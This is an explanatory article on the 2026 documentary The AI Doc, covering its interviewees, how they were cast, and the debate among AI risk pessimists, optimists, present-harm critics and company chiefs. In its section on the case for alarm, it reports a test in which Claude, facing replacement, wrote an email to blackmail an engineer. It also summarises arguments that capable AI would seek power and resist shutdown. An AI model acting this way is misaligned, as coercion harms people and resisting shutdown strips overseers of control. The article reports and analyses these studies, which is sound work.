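# The AI Doc: who is interviewed and what range of views the film shows

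## Who appears in The AI Doc, and how were they chosen?

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a 104-minute American documentary about artificial intelligence. Daniel Roher, who won an Academy Award for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell, who makes short stop-motion documentaries. Its five producers include Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in US cinemas on 27 March. It was on Netflix by mid-September, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). Roher appears throughout the film as an expectant father who wants to know what sort of world his son will live in. He told the trade site TheWrap that he had proposed this framing on a Zoom call, out of "an ADHD impulse". Silverstein's *"The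 AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026), published on the festival's site, reports that Tyrell was also expecting a child and that the two babies were born a week apart.

The film uses "apocaloptimist" for someone who takes both the danger and the promise of AI seriously and wants to act on both. Roher told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that he expects neither salvation nor apocalypse but "both at the same time", and that people can still influence the outcome. The word describes an attitude more than a forecast, and one that has been hard to keep up. Roher said "I'm really scared" on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) in October 2026, after a run of AI-driven hacks and other incidents.

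### The people on screen

Much of the argument in the film is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. Several interviewees work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. In *Movie Review*, however, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that he could not remember the film using the word "alignment".

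Four groups of interviewees have positions distinct enough to name:

- **Risk pessimists** think advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. The film and its reviewers often call them "doomers".
- **Technology optimists** expect AI to bring great abundance and health. They include accelerationists, who want the industry to build it faster.
- **Present-harm critics** stress what AI and its industry do now, such as deepfakes, labour exploitation, resource use and the concentration of power. Many of them reject talk of superintelligence as hype.
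- **Company heads** are the chief executives of the leading AI developers.

Skulljoy, a small film database, has the fullest cast list, crediting 35 interviewees with their job titles. Other accounts agree with the list where they overlap, though it is not the studio's own record. For example, thezvi describes what Jeffrey Ladish and Ajeya Cotra explain on screen, and the Center for Humane Technology names Randima Fernando. Shorter cast lists omit all three. The table uses Skulljoy's names and most of its job titles. The grouping is a judgement, firm for the people whom reviewers name as belonging to a group and less certain for the rest.

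| Interviewee | Who they are | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Risk pessimist |
| Connor Leahy | Founder and head of the AI company Conjecture | Risk pessimist |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Executive director, Palisade Research | Risk pessimist |
| Ajeya Cotra | Adviser on AI risk | Risk pessimist |
| Dan Hendrycks | Executive director, Center for AI Safety | Risk pessimist |
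| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI researcher and whistleblower | Risk pessimist |
| Peter Diamandis | Founder of XPRIZE, which runs technology prizes | Technology optimist |
| Guillaume Verdon | Head of Extropic AI; known online as the accelerationist "Beff Jezos" | Technology optimist |
| Peter Lee | President, Microsoft Research | Technology optimist |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection AI | Technology optimist |
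| Shaw Walters | Founder, Eliza Labs | Technology optimist |
| Rocky Yu | Founder and head of AGI House | Technology optimist |
| Emily M. Bender | Linguist, University of Washington | Present-harm critic |
| Timnit Gebru | Founder of the research institute DAIR | Present-harm critic |
| Karen Hao | Reporter on AI | Present-harm critic |
| Deborah Raji | Researcher, UC Berkeley | Present-harm critic |
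| Ramesh Srinivasan | Professor of information studies, UCLA | Present-harm critic |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Company head |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Company head |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Company head |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder, Anthropic | None |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and former chief scientist, OpenAI | None |
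| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | None |
| Jan Leike | Co-leads alignment science at Anthropic | None |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist, Université de Montréal | None |
| Tristan Harris | Co-founder, Center for Humane Technology | None |
| Aza Raskin | Co-founder, Center for Humane Technology and Earth Species Project | None |
| Randima Fernando | Co-founder, Center for Humane Technology | None |
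| Yuval Noah Harari | Historian and author | None |
| Jason Matheny | President of the think tank RAND | None |
| Sneha Revanur | Founder of the advocacy group Encode | None |
| David Evan Harris | Public scholar, UC Berkeley | None |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Computer scientist, Stanford | None |
| Nitasha Tiku | Technology culture reporter, *The Washington Post* | None |
| Liv Boeree | Game theory expert and podcast host | None |

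The last group is the largest. Tristan Harris, one of the film's central voices, warns of disaster but accepts most of what the optimists promise, and he argues for a path between racing ahead and shutting everything down. Raskin works with him at the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on technology's effects on society, and also uses AI to try to decode animal communication through Earth Species Project. Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research that modern AI is based on, and has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn about it. Harari is a historian with no stake in the technical dispute. Daniela Amodei helps run a company whose chief executive, her brother, talks openly about the risks, but the film puts her among the optimists. thezvi found that "very curious", since she spends nearly all her time on the benefits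 but never dismisses the dangers.

The film's running order doesn't sort people neatly either. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026), Decca Muldowney and Bender counted roughly four blocks of interviews. They found the third confusing because Roher presents it as talks with new people, but many of its clips come from conversations the audience has already seen.

Roher did not interview some of the famous people in the film. Skulljoy marks 23 people as archive footage, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has become prominent for his warnings about AI; the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; and the heads of xAI and Meta, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The 23 also include two people whom AI has affected directly. Matthew Raine's teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and Michal Šimečka, a Slovak politician,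 was the target of a deepfake. Sutskever rarely gives interviews, but the cinematographer Lowell Meyer recalls filming him. In Film Obsessive's *DP Lowell A. Meyer on The AI Doc*, Meyer gives Sutskever and Altman as examples of people who had only about an hour to spare.

Three of the interviewees currently work at Anthropic (both Amodeis and Leike) and two work at Google DeepMind. The film also interviews Altman of OpenAI and two people who left that company. Nobody on the list works for a Chinese developer, although the race with China is one of the film's subjects.

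### How the producers found them

The film began with two of its interviewees, Harris and Raskin. Kwan and Wang had met them while promoting *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Wang had listened to hundreds of hours of their podcast. Not long after ChatGPT came out, Harris and Raskin contacted the two filmmakers to ask how much they knew about AI. Kwan told this story on the same podcast, in Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, and said everyone in that early conversation agreed that the technology was coming and that the world was not ready for it. Another producer, Ted Tremper, became interested in the subject through a Harris and Raskin talk that Kwan sent him. Newsday reported that Harris has no financial stake in the film. Still, much of the team first learned about AI from people with a definite view of it, and all three of the organisation's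 co-founders appear in the film.

Tremper, whose background is in comedy and journalism, did most of the work of finding interviewees. Three weeks after the March 2023 Oscars, he emailed more than 80 leaders in the field, and six replied. Those six, and many off-the-record conversations that followed, eventually led the team to the chief executives. In *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview on the website of the film's distributor, Focus Features, Kwan described the result as a map of where everyone stood, with trust won "from the bottom all the way to the top". Reporters use this method to cover closed industries, and its known weakness is that contacts tend to lead to people they already know and respect.

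Tremper seems to have cast well beyond the first six. He told the Center for Humane Technology that he had personally interviewed over a hundred people for background and had confidential sources, current or former employees, at every lab. Silverstein puts the whole team's preliminary interviews at roughly 140. These led to more than 40 on-camera interviews and some 3,300 pages of transcript. If Skulljoy's list of 35 is complete, at least six people were filmed but left out of the final cut. The team first hoped to finish in about nine months to a year but took almost three years.

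Tremper opened every interview by asking "What is AI?" and closed by asking how the filmmakers could ruin a documentary on the subject. The answers helped him tell the camps apart. Some people feared a killer-robot movie that showed only disasters. Others said the film would fail if it gave too little room to their view that talk of powerful AI is hype meant to drive up share prices. According to Wang, Tremper asked each guest to convince him, so that the film could present their view properly. Among the producers, Wang got involved out of concern for the environment, and Diane Becker fought for female and diverse voices. Nine of the 35 interviewees are women, and four of those nine are among the five present-harm critics. None of the nine women is a company head, and Daniela Amodei is the only woman reviewers name in the optimists' part of the film.

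Bender, who is one of the nine, writes with Muldowney that most of the experts "seem to have been culled" from *TIME* magazine's 2023 list of 100 influential people in AI. They give no count to support this impression. The list is unlikely to be the only source, because *TIME* published it in September 2023, about five months after Tremper's first emails, but it may well have guided later invitations. A simpler explanation is that the magazine and the producers both looked for people who were already prominent that year, which would produce much the same overlap. Bender's underlying point that the film relies on established names would still mostly hold.

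### Getting the company heads

Roher wanted to interview the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and he got the first three. "Most of them started by saying no," he said in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, and he credited Tremper, who "just kept circling back". He told TheWrap that the team made a "full-court press" through anyone with a connection, asking "Who do you know that knows this guy's chief of staff?" and, if they couldn't reach a chief of staff, asking about the babysitter.

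In their accounts, the filmmakers neither mention nor rule out terms such as questions agreed in advance or a right to see the cut. The companies seem to have been content with the film. Muldowney and Bender cite a *Variety* report that the press teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed, and they hold this against the film.

Access was also brief. Meyer told Film Obsessive that the crew could not go back to someone like Altman for a second session, so when the edit needed more, they filmed Roher alone, asking a follow-up question or reacting. Some exchanges in the film may therefore not be continuous conversation.

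Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg appears in the film, and accounts of why differ. Silverstein writes that both declined, while Fortune (2026) says only that Roher tried to talk to them without success. Roher told Toronto Life that the team did get Musk to agree, "but he ghosted us at the last minute". Becker and Tremper gave the same account on a radio programme, according to the episode note for The Business' *A human conversation with the producers of 'The AI Doc'* (2026), and thezvi writes that Musk said yes and then got too busy. Since three people who made the film agree, theirs is the account to trust, and "declined" is wrong or at least incomplete for Musk. Zuckerberg never said yes. Without the two men, no interviewee speaks for Meta or xAI.

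## What do the pessimists and the optimists say, and how are they set against each other?

Roher starts with the pessimists and turns to the optimists only after the pessimists have frightened him. He talks to each side separately, so the clash between them comes largely from the editing.

### The case for alarm

Roher takes the role of a layman from the start. In a clip shown on The Oprah Podcast's *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, he interrupts an interviewee's account of superintelligence to say that it "sounds like sci-fi bullshit to me".

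Jeffrey Ladish gives him a reason to take the idea seriously. Researchers call the argument instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals converge on the same instruments for reaching them. thezvi retells Ladish's version, which comes to roughly this:

1. An AI system has some goal, and it hardly matters which.
2. Power helps with almost any goal. Survival helps too, since you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.
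3. A capable system will therefore tend to gather power and resist shutdown, even if nobody asked it to and it hates no one.
4. If it is also far stronger than people, it will treat them as road builders treat an anthill that lies in the path of a highway.

The film presents one experiment as evidence for the third step. On Winfrey's podcast, Aza Raskin described how Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's emails. Claude found out that the engineers planned to replace it and that the lead engineer was having an affair, and it wrote an email to blackmail him. The test shows that a model can behave this way when its goal and its survival are at stake. The situation was artificial, so the test is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

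Connor Leahy argues more briefly that making things smarter and more capable than ourselves is not safe, and that nobody needs a further reason to believe it. This is a claim about the burden of proof. People control their surroundings mostly by being the most capable creatures in them, so anyone who proposes to give that up should have to show that it will end well. Leahy's argument doesn't depend on how a disaster would unfold, which makes it hard to refute but also gives viewers no way to judge whether the danger is one in a hundred or nine in ten.

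Eliezer Yudkowsky asks viewers to imagine sharing a planet with much smarter beings that don't care about them and want other things. He concludes that they should not like their chances. When Roher asks about the collapse of humanity, Yudkowsky corrects him with "The abrupt extermination." Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* calls this the ultimate doomer proclamation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reviewed the film on his blog and knows many of the people in it, says that Daniel Kokotajlo and several others make much the same case, that advanced AI is unsafe for people for more or less the reason that people are unsafe for orangutans and dodos.

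thezvi lists Ajeya Cotra among those who explain the danger but doesn't credit her with a separate argument, so she probably adds detail to the others' case.

All of this assumes that a powerful AI's goals would leave people out, a premise that gets little time on screen. An AI whose goal was for people to flourish would also find power useful, but would use it to help them. The alignment problem is whether developers can give an AI that goal, and thezvi found this problem missing from the film. Interviewees do say that developers grow AI models rather than program them, which partly explains the problem.

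The other half is in a viewers' guide published in March 2026 by MIRI, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began as accelerationist but later changed its position. According to the guide, developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of data and let an algorithm adjust hundreds of billions of numbers until the outputs look right. This trains the system's behaviour, but developers can only guess what the system wants. In MIRI's example, an AI trained to paint a house red may have learned to care about red houses, but it may equally have learned to seek approval, to enjoy moving a brush or to like bright colours. All four would produce the same red house, and the differences would show only when the AI was in a new situation or became powerful enough to act on what it had learned.

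The omission seems to have weakened the film. Hyman Rosen, an accelerationist who commented on Aaronson's review, came away thinking that nearly all the pessimists feared economic disruption and human misuse, not an AI acting on its own. Aaronson told him this was wrong. One commenter is weak evidence, but the mistake is easy to make if no one has explained why an AI might have aims its makers never chose.

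### Roher asks for hope

The first part of the film ends with Roher distressed. *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (Ostrovsky, 2026) takes its title from the question he asks Tristan Harris. "It's not good news," Harris replies, visibly affected, and the camera cuts away. Roher's wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, then pushes him to find something hopeful, according to Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World?* (2026). He asks whether there is a way to be an optimist about this. thezvi admires his openness about his motive and describes what follows as a quest to stop freaking out, whatever the truth might be.

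Peter Diamandis, the first optimist to speak, says that technology has done great things for people throughout history and that AI will bring "a glorious period of human transformation". He and the other optimists promise every child a patient tutor and excellent health care, along with longer lives, cheap food, clean energy and an end to pandemics. They say people could follow their passions instead of working for a wage. Guillaume Verdon says there is much more of this to come. The optimists answer fears about AI by saying that people have always been afraid of new technology, and that this fear is natural and can even be useful. One interviewee reverses the pessimists' question by asking whether humanity can survive without AGI, and gives an asteroid strike as an example of a threat it might need saving from.

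Daniela Amodei is more measured. She says that society has to think about how it wants to use the technology, and asks, "We, the humans, what do we want it to do for us?" MIRI's guide criticizes this line for hiding "a massive assumption", that a mind more capable than people in every way will do what people want. The criticism is fair if she was talking about superintelligence, but her question is sensible if she meant the systems Anthropic sells today, which mostly do what their users ask. The film doesn't clearly distinguish between the two.

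Harris and other pessimists then reply, readily agreeing that the benefits are real but saying that they don't remove the danger. Roher also ties particular promises to particular threats, such as a personal tutor that could become a personal propagandist. In one animation, his grown-up son lives on a Greek island as a poet or painter, until the island dissolves into a homeless encampment.

The order of the film steers viewers more than Tremper suggested when he told Ostrovsky that he wanted them to "go on their own adventure" among the perspectives. The pessimists speak first and return to comment on what the optimists have said. In reviewers' accounts, no optimist explains where Ladish's or Yudkowsky's reasoning goes wrong.

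### Would you have a child now?

Roher asks many of his interviewees on both sides whether this is a good time to have a child. Fox News calls their answers one of the most jarring signs of how far apart the two camps are. Business Insider collected the company leaders' answers. Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts* preserves some of the English wording, while Yoonseo Lee of the South Korean site DigitalToday covers more people. Reid Hoffman's answer comes from techyes' *The ai doc or how i became an apocaloptimist review*.

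| Interviewee | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | He won't have one as things stand | thezvi |
| Peter Diamandis | There is no better time | Book and Film Globe |
| Reid Hoffman | Now is the ideal time to become a parent | techyes |
| Daniela Amodei | "A great time to have a kid"; she will probably have another | Briefly |
| Sam Altman | "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March" | Silverstein |
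| Demis Hassabis | Having children is a wonderful idea | Lee |
| Dario Amodei | Too uncertain to say; do what you were going to do anyway | Lee |

Accounts differ on how Dario Amodei answered the question of whether to have children. Briefly reports that the industry's leaders were consistently in favour. Lee writes that Amodei saw clear reasons to hesitate, and thezvi mentions him alongside the worried people who said no. Lee and thezvi agree on the substance of his answer, which was to do what you would have done anyway. Lee adds that Amodei admitted this wasn't satisfying and said it was the only answer he could give. He declined to let AI settle the matter either way, so it is wrong to count him as a yes or a no.

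The sources disagree in a similar way about Yudkowsky. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk*, writes that Yudkowsky advises against bringing any more children into the world. According to thezvi, Yudkowsky was speaking only for himself, and none of the worried interviewees tried to dissuade anyone else from having children. thezvi's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and Liedtke's reads like a one-line summary of a bleak interview.

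One unnamed interviewee says that "now is the best possible time in human history to have a child". Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026), a report on a campus screening, contrasts that line with silences and an unattributed warning that AI "is the last mistake humans will ever get to make". Silverstein quotes the warning as a general one, so it may not have been a reply to the question about children.

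The question about having children works very well as drama because people have to say what they would do with their own lives, but it is a poor measure of what they believe about AI. Someone could think catastrophe likely and still have a baby, or think it unlikely and not want one. thezvi takes the existential risk seriously but sides with the optimists here, because he thinks a child is better off with whatever time there is than with none. Altman says he isn't worried about children growing up with AI, but also that they will never be smarter than an AI in raw IQ, which another parent might find alarming. Editing may also have made the split between the camps look neater. The team had far more material than it could use, and a pessimist who spoke warmly about having children would have weakened the contrast.

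### How soon?

The film's most frightening remark about timing comes from Harris. According to Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, he says he has friends in AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". In Splice Today's version, they "don't expect their children to make it to high school". Book and Film Globe describes them as working "in A.I." generally, but the other two reviews specify AI risk. The difference matters because people who choose to work on the dangers of a technology are likely to be more worried about it than their colleagues are.

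Harris is repeating what acquaintances expect, and he doesn't give a date. American children usually start high school at about 14, which would be 2038 for a baby born in 2024 and 2032 for a child who was six that year. Tallerico reasonably takes the remark to mean within the next decade, but the remark doesn't show whether the parents had two years or twelve in mind.

Other dates in the film are equally vague. In one of the clips on Winfrey's podcast, a speaker says that AI systems could become superhuman "possibly this decade". Tallerico mentions an expert who suggests that everyone could have AI chips in their brains by the 2030s. This may well be Diamandis, since he talks about connecting brains to the cloud, according to Splice Today. If so, the optimists and the pessimists expect enormous change over much the same period but disagree about what it will do to people. According to Saulo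 Ferreira's review for Reviews on Reels, one technologist tells Roher the film will be out of date as soon as it premieres.

MIRI's guide gives the companies a good chance of building AI that is broadly more intelligent than any human within "months or years", although it acknowledges that no one really knows. Its main evidence is the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Four years earlier, language models managed ten-second tasks with 80% accuracy. Two years after that they could do one-minute tasks, and by March 2026 they could do tasks that take hours or even days. The guide also quotes Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic who is not interviewed in the film, as saying that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". MIRI finds it telling that even a sceptic's estimate is now so short. That is a fair point about how opinion has moved, but predicting catastrophe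 from human-level AI still requires the pessimists' argument about goals.

### Does the past count as an argument?

thezvi boils the optimists' case down to one line: technology was good before, so it will be good now. The record does count for something. People have predicted ruin many times and have mostly been wrong, and towards the end of the film older members of Roher's family recall that the world seemed about to end when they were young, at the dawn of nuclear weapons.

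But the pessimists have given a reason why AI is different. Printing presses and power stations had no goals of their own and could not outwit the people who ran them. Aaronson raised this objection with Rosen, who had compared cautious AI policy to America's failure to build high-speed rail. Aaronson wrote that you can argue that AI will never be to us what we were to dodos, or that no one would be careless enough to misalign it, but you can't answer an argument specific to AGI by repeating analogies that would not apply if the argument were correct. The record of past survival is also limited as evidence, because anyone alive to consult it would see a history of survival, however lucky that survival had been.

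thezvi cites the economist Robin Hanson for the point that there are better arguments for thinking the risk low, and adds that nobody seems to have brought them to the film. The writer Aella left the cinema angry at the optimists for this. thezvi was not angry, and thought the empty pitch was informative, because it let outsiders see that the "nothing to worry about" side has no good arguments. That goes too far. A film can show only what its optimists said and its editors kept, and Roher was making something that a general audience could follow. A careful technical reply would have been among the first things to go.

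Such a reply can start from the same history. Earlier technologies turned out well because engineers learned from each boiler explosion and aircraft crash and made the next machine safer. If AI improves step by step, its early failures will be small enough to survive and will teach developers what to fix. Several commenters on Aaronson's blog defended parts of this view. Rosen wanted to go full speed ahead and fix problems after they happen. Another, who signs as "cananon", added that a succession of better-aligned AIs will help people make the repairs, and that medicine has always relied on trial and error. This step-by-step argument is much better than the one in the film's optimistic section, because it gives a reason why the record of earlier technologies should carry over to AI. Altman, who wants to release systems gradually and test them as he goes, comes closest to it later in the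 film.

Its weak point is the assumption that failures will be both visible and survivable. Danylo Yakymenko, another commenter, replied that nobody can fix a mistake that has killed everyone. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy disputed that AIs are becoming better aligned at all. She wrote that developers patch each failure as it appears and get systems that usually behave well in situations broadly like those they trained on, with no assurance about other situations. MIRI's guide similarly argues against relying on safety tests, since a test on today's model can't show what a far more capable one would do. The guide also warns that AI might begin to improve itself without human help at a hard-to-predict threshold. In that case there might be no series of small accidents to learn from.

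"cananon" also attacked the premise that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. He argued that a truly intelligent agent would come to value cooperation and other complex forms of life, and would find it easier to build its own power supply than to destroy humanity for the existing one. Joshua Zelinsky replied that one would have to be confident enough in this to bet everything on it, and that the values all clever minds agree on might be repugnant to people. The argument from gradual repair is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory about what every superintelligence would want. It is a good reason to think that the chance of disaster is lower than Yudkowsky thinks, but not that it is low enough to ignore.

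MIRI compares the odds of an AI catastrophe with the risks that other industries accept. NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance that a crewed launch will kill its crew. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, which is about 27 to 68 times as high. His figure is a personal judgement, whereas engineers can calculate much of NASA's, but even if his estimate were several times too high, the risk would still exceed NASA's limit.

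The guide proposes a long-term international ban on developing smarter-than-human AI, possibly modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Governments could check compliance by tracking the specialised hardware that advanced AI needs, because only a few firms make it and one key machine comes only from ASML. The film presents Harris's middle path and does not call for such a ban.

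## What do the present-harm critics and the company heads say?

The pessimists and the optimists both expect AI to become enormously powerful. Many of the present-harm critics doubt this, and Roher's conversations with them shift to what companies are already selling. He then concludes that a handful of chief executives hold most of the power, and interviews the three who agreed to talk to him.

### Harms that need no superintelligence

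Silverstein says the harms in the film include suicides connected with ChatGPT, deepfake abuse, apps that generate nude images and the environmental cost of data centres. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) adds water use and governments that fake videos for political ends. According to thezvi, deepfakes, inequality and lost jobs get most of the attention, but nobody examines any particular claim in depth. He calls this group's worries "boogeymen". He accepts that deepfakes are a real problem, though contained for now, and dismisses some other concerns as "nonzero but essentially fake". He probably means water and electricity, since he says the film wisely doesn't focus on the fake concerns.

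On jobs, one interviewee says of AI workers, "They don't need breaks. They won't join a union." The joke implies that human workers would lose bargaining power. They get a share of what they produce partly because they can refuse to produce it, and an employer whose machines do the same work doesn't need to bargain with them. The optimists promise a world where nobody has to work. TheWrap objects that such a society can't function if it still runs on capitalism, because insurance companies, for example, will still want money from people who have lost their jobs to AI. The film raises this problem late and only briefly. It should have explored it further, because the optimists would need to answer the objection even if their predictions about the technology were right.

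Tyrell came out of the project with a similar worry. In Info-Tech's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative*, he said companies present AI as a tool for everyone, but its use by billions of people makes the already powerful richer and better able to influence governments.

Karen Hao concentrates on the companies. She and Daniel Kokotajlo talk at length about how AI products reflect the firms that build them, according to techyes, whose reviewer thought the film was much stronger here. The pairing is unexpected because Kokotajlo fears AGI, while Hao doubts the idea is sound. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), she describes "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley and says that AGI is not a "scientifically grounded" concept. She has a point, since researchers have never agreed on a test for it. But a vague concept is no reason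 to expect AI systems to stop improving, and researchers don't need a definition of AGI to measure the lengthening tasks that MIRI cites.

Emily Bender agreed to be in the film because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the public discussion of AI and inform his audience. Muldowney and Bender criticize two claims that he did not challenge. One speaker says that AI can generate images and video "from scratch". They reply that it can do so only because developers built it from huge collections of images and video, much of it stolen. Another speaker says that language models learn patterns, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, and concludes that AI can "uncover the patterns of the entire universe". Bender objects that people use the word "AI" for many different technologies, including some that don't exist yet, which makes what one system can do seem like evidence of what the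 others can do.

The first correction also affects money, because if image generators depend on other people's work, those people have a claim to be asked and paid. TheWrap found it strange that documentary makers, of all people, left the taking of artists' work out of the film. Off screen, the filmmakers feel strongly about it. Tremper told Info-Tech that he doesn't believe any ethical generative model exists yet, and that artists should fight for consent, compensation and transparency. Tyrell brought up another group audiences rarely hear about, workers in the Global South who rate models' answers so developers can train on the ratings.

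Timnit Gebru connects AI with a rise of "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley, but Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* notes that she appears only briefly. Reviewers say even less about Deborah Raji and Ramesh Srinivasan. Tremper told Info-Tech that Raji took part in a campaign that shamed Amazon into no longer licensing its facial recognition software to the police, because it was so bad at identifying people of colour that it led to false arrests. He added that Amazon also owns Ring, the doorbell-camera company, and that firms will keep looking for the most profitable use of what they have until their incentives change.

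### The race and the middle path

The film next covers those incentives. Connor Leahy returns to say that having several projects race for AGI is the worst possible situation. Each company fears that if it slows down, a less careful rival will reach AGI first, and governments fear the same about other countries.

Tristan Harris wants a narrow path between releasing ever stronger AI systems without restriction and shutting AI down. He argues that if developers "let it rip", people will misuse the systems disastrously. In his view, a shutdown would deprive humanity of AI's benefits and would work only if every country joined in, including China. Tremper called this path "an impossible needle to thread" on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast.

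On the same podcast, Harris gave his main reason for not simply adding up the good and the bad, which is that the worst harms can cancel the benefits. A bioweapon can leave the world unable to enjoy its cancer drugs, but those drugs do nothing to prevent a bioweapon. This is a good argument for dealing with the gravest dangers first, but it doesn't establish how fast AI development should go.

thezvi agrees that unrestricted release would end badly but thinks the film never properly shows why. He would have added that if everyone has a sufficiently advanced AI, people must let their AIs compete for resources and run their lives for them, or fall behind those who do. The AIs would then be in charge even if nobody had misused them.

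He also doubts the film's claim that the lab with the least safety wins. The claim assumes that making a system safe makes it less useful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax, and he says this effect hasn't been large so far. It also assumes that the competitors are roughly equal, because a developer far enough ahead could be careful and still keep its lead. The point about usefulness is fair for current products, since customers generally want a model that does what they ask. But some precautions mainly take time, and a rival could catch up during six months of testing before a release.

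A bigger difficulty with the middle path is that a slowdown, like a full stop, needs everyone's agreement, since whoever ignores it gains. That need is partly why Harris rejects a full stop. A slowdown could even be harder to police, because inspectors can probably tell whether a giant data centre is running more easily than whether its owner is running it responsibly. thezvi was disappointed that nobody in the film explains how such agreement might be possible, though he accepted that this may have been beyond its scope.

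Harris told Democracy Now! that the race will be different once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. In game theory terms, a country that thinks it can win does best by racing, whatever the others do. Once it believes the race will end in ruin for everyone, it does better to hold back as long as the others do too. Each side would still need a way to know that the others were holding back.

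Harris and Raskin's precedent is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that more than 100 million people watched in a single night in 1983. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, and in 1987 he signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to begin cutting nuclear arsenals. Harris admits that *The Day After* was not a complete solution. Kwan also pointed out to the Center for Humane Technology that nuclear war has one obvious worst case to show on screen, while AI has so many that "you could make a million movies". Viewers who leave with many different fears may not all demand the same thing.

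Tremper prefers the example of human cloning. He told Info-Tech that countries have had the technology for decades and have enormous incentives to use it, for super-soldiers or organ farms, yet society decided not to. His example refutes the idea that people always build whatever they can. But no large industry was earning money from human clones when governments decided against cloning, while AI companies already have customers and investors who would lose out if development stopped.

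### Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Roher's conversation with Sam Altman is friendly but sombre. They congratulate each other on starting families. Roher says the film began when he tried an image generator, "probably yours", and was terrified and impressed. Altman calls this the usual reaction and acknowledges that the whole thing is scary. In a clip that Info-Tech played, Roher asks for a promise that this will go well and gets the answer "That is impossible."

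Altman could hardly have said anything else, given how he proposes to make AI safe. thezvi summarises the method as iterative deployment and testing, and a developer who learns what goes wrong from each release can't guarantee the result beforehand. Altman argues for trusting OpenAI in particular because it can use its lead over other companies to make AI safe. That would make sense if OpenAI could spend months on safety without losing its lead, but thezvi thinks Altman couldn't fairly claim a lead over Anthropic even at the time of filming. The plan also gives every other company a reason to catch up, and none of them can count on staying ahead for long.

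Dario Amodei says that the companies need government help with coordination and safety. In the film's best-known remark about whether anyone can stop, he tells Roher that "This train isn't going to stop" and that anyone who steps in front of it is "just going to get squished", according to Liedtke's report. The two statements are consistent if he means that no single company can end the race by dropping out and that only governments can slow everyone at once. The metaphor is still convenient for Amodei, who runs one of the companies in the race. The producers reject it. Wang told the Center for Humane Technology that the inevitability of the present course is a "lie", and that how people use the technology is up to them.

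Demis Hassabis says coordination must be international, and he spends much of his time in the film on the benefits he cares about most. He is right that one country's rules won't bind a developer in another. But companies and governments can also use this point as an excuse not to slow down, because each can say it's ready to do so when the others are.

Toronto Life asked Roher to compare Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Roher said Altman was the scariest. He considered Altman a genius communicator but found his views on how companies are rolling out AI "insufficient". Amodei reminded him of someone describing a high school full of kids he likes and doesn't like, which Roher found terrifying in a person with so much influence. He also objected that Amodei has no children, but admitted this was unfair. Roher preferred Hassabis, whom he called "thoughtful, humble and curious".

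### Did Roher go too easy on them?

TheWrap criticized the film for giving equal credence to both sides without addressing the "gigantic conflict of interest" of Altman, Amodei and other company representatives, who have a financial stake in persuading everyone to adopt AI quickly. Alix Dunn, host of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, said that nobody in the film asks critical questions and she felt she had watched "industry propaganda". Chuck Bowen of *Style Weekly*, in a review excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, wrote that there may be a case for trusting people who grow more powerful every day, but that Roher and Tyrell do not make it.

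thezvi agrees that Roher didn't grill the chief executives and thinks he was right not to. Roher lacks the technical knowledge to press them on the hardest points, and a friendly conversation was more likely to put them in an earnest mood than a combative one. Tremper likewise says that Roher is "in so far over his head", and that letting the audience see this is part of the point. Tremper also argues that these executives differ from the industrialists who hid the dangers of asbestos or leaded petrol, because they have said publicly that their product could cause catastrophic harm.

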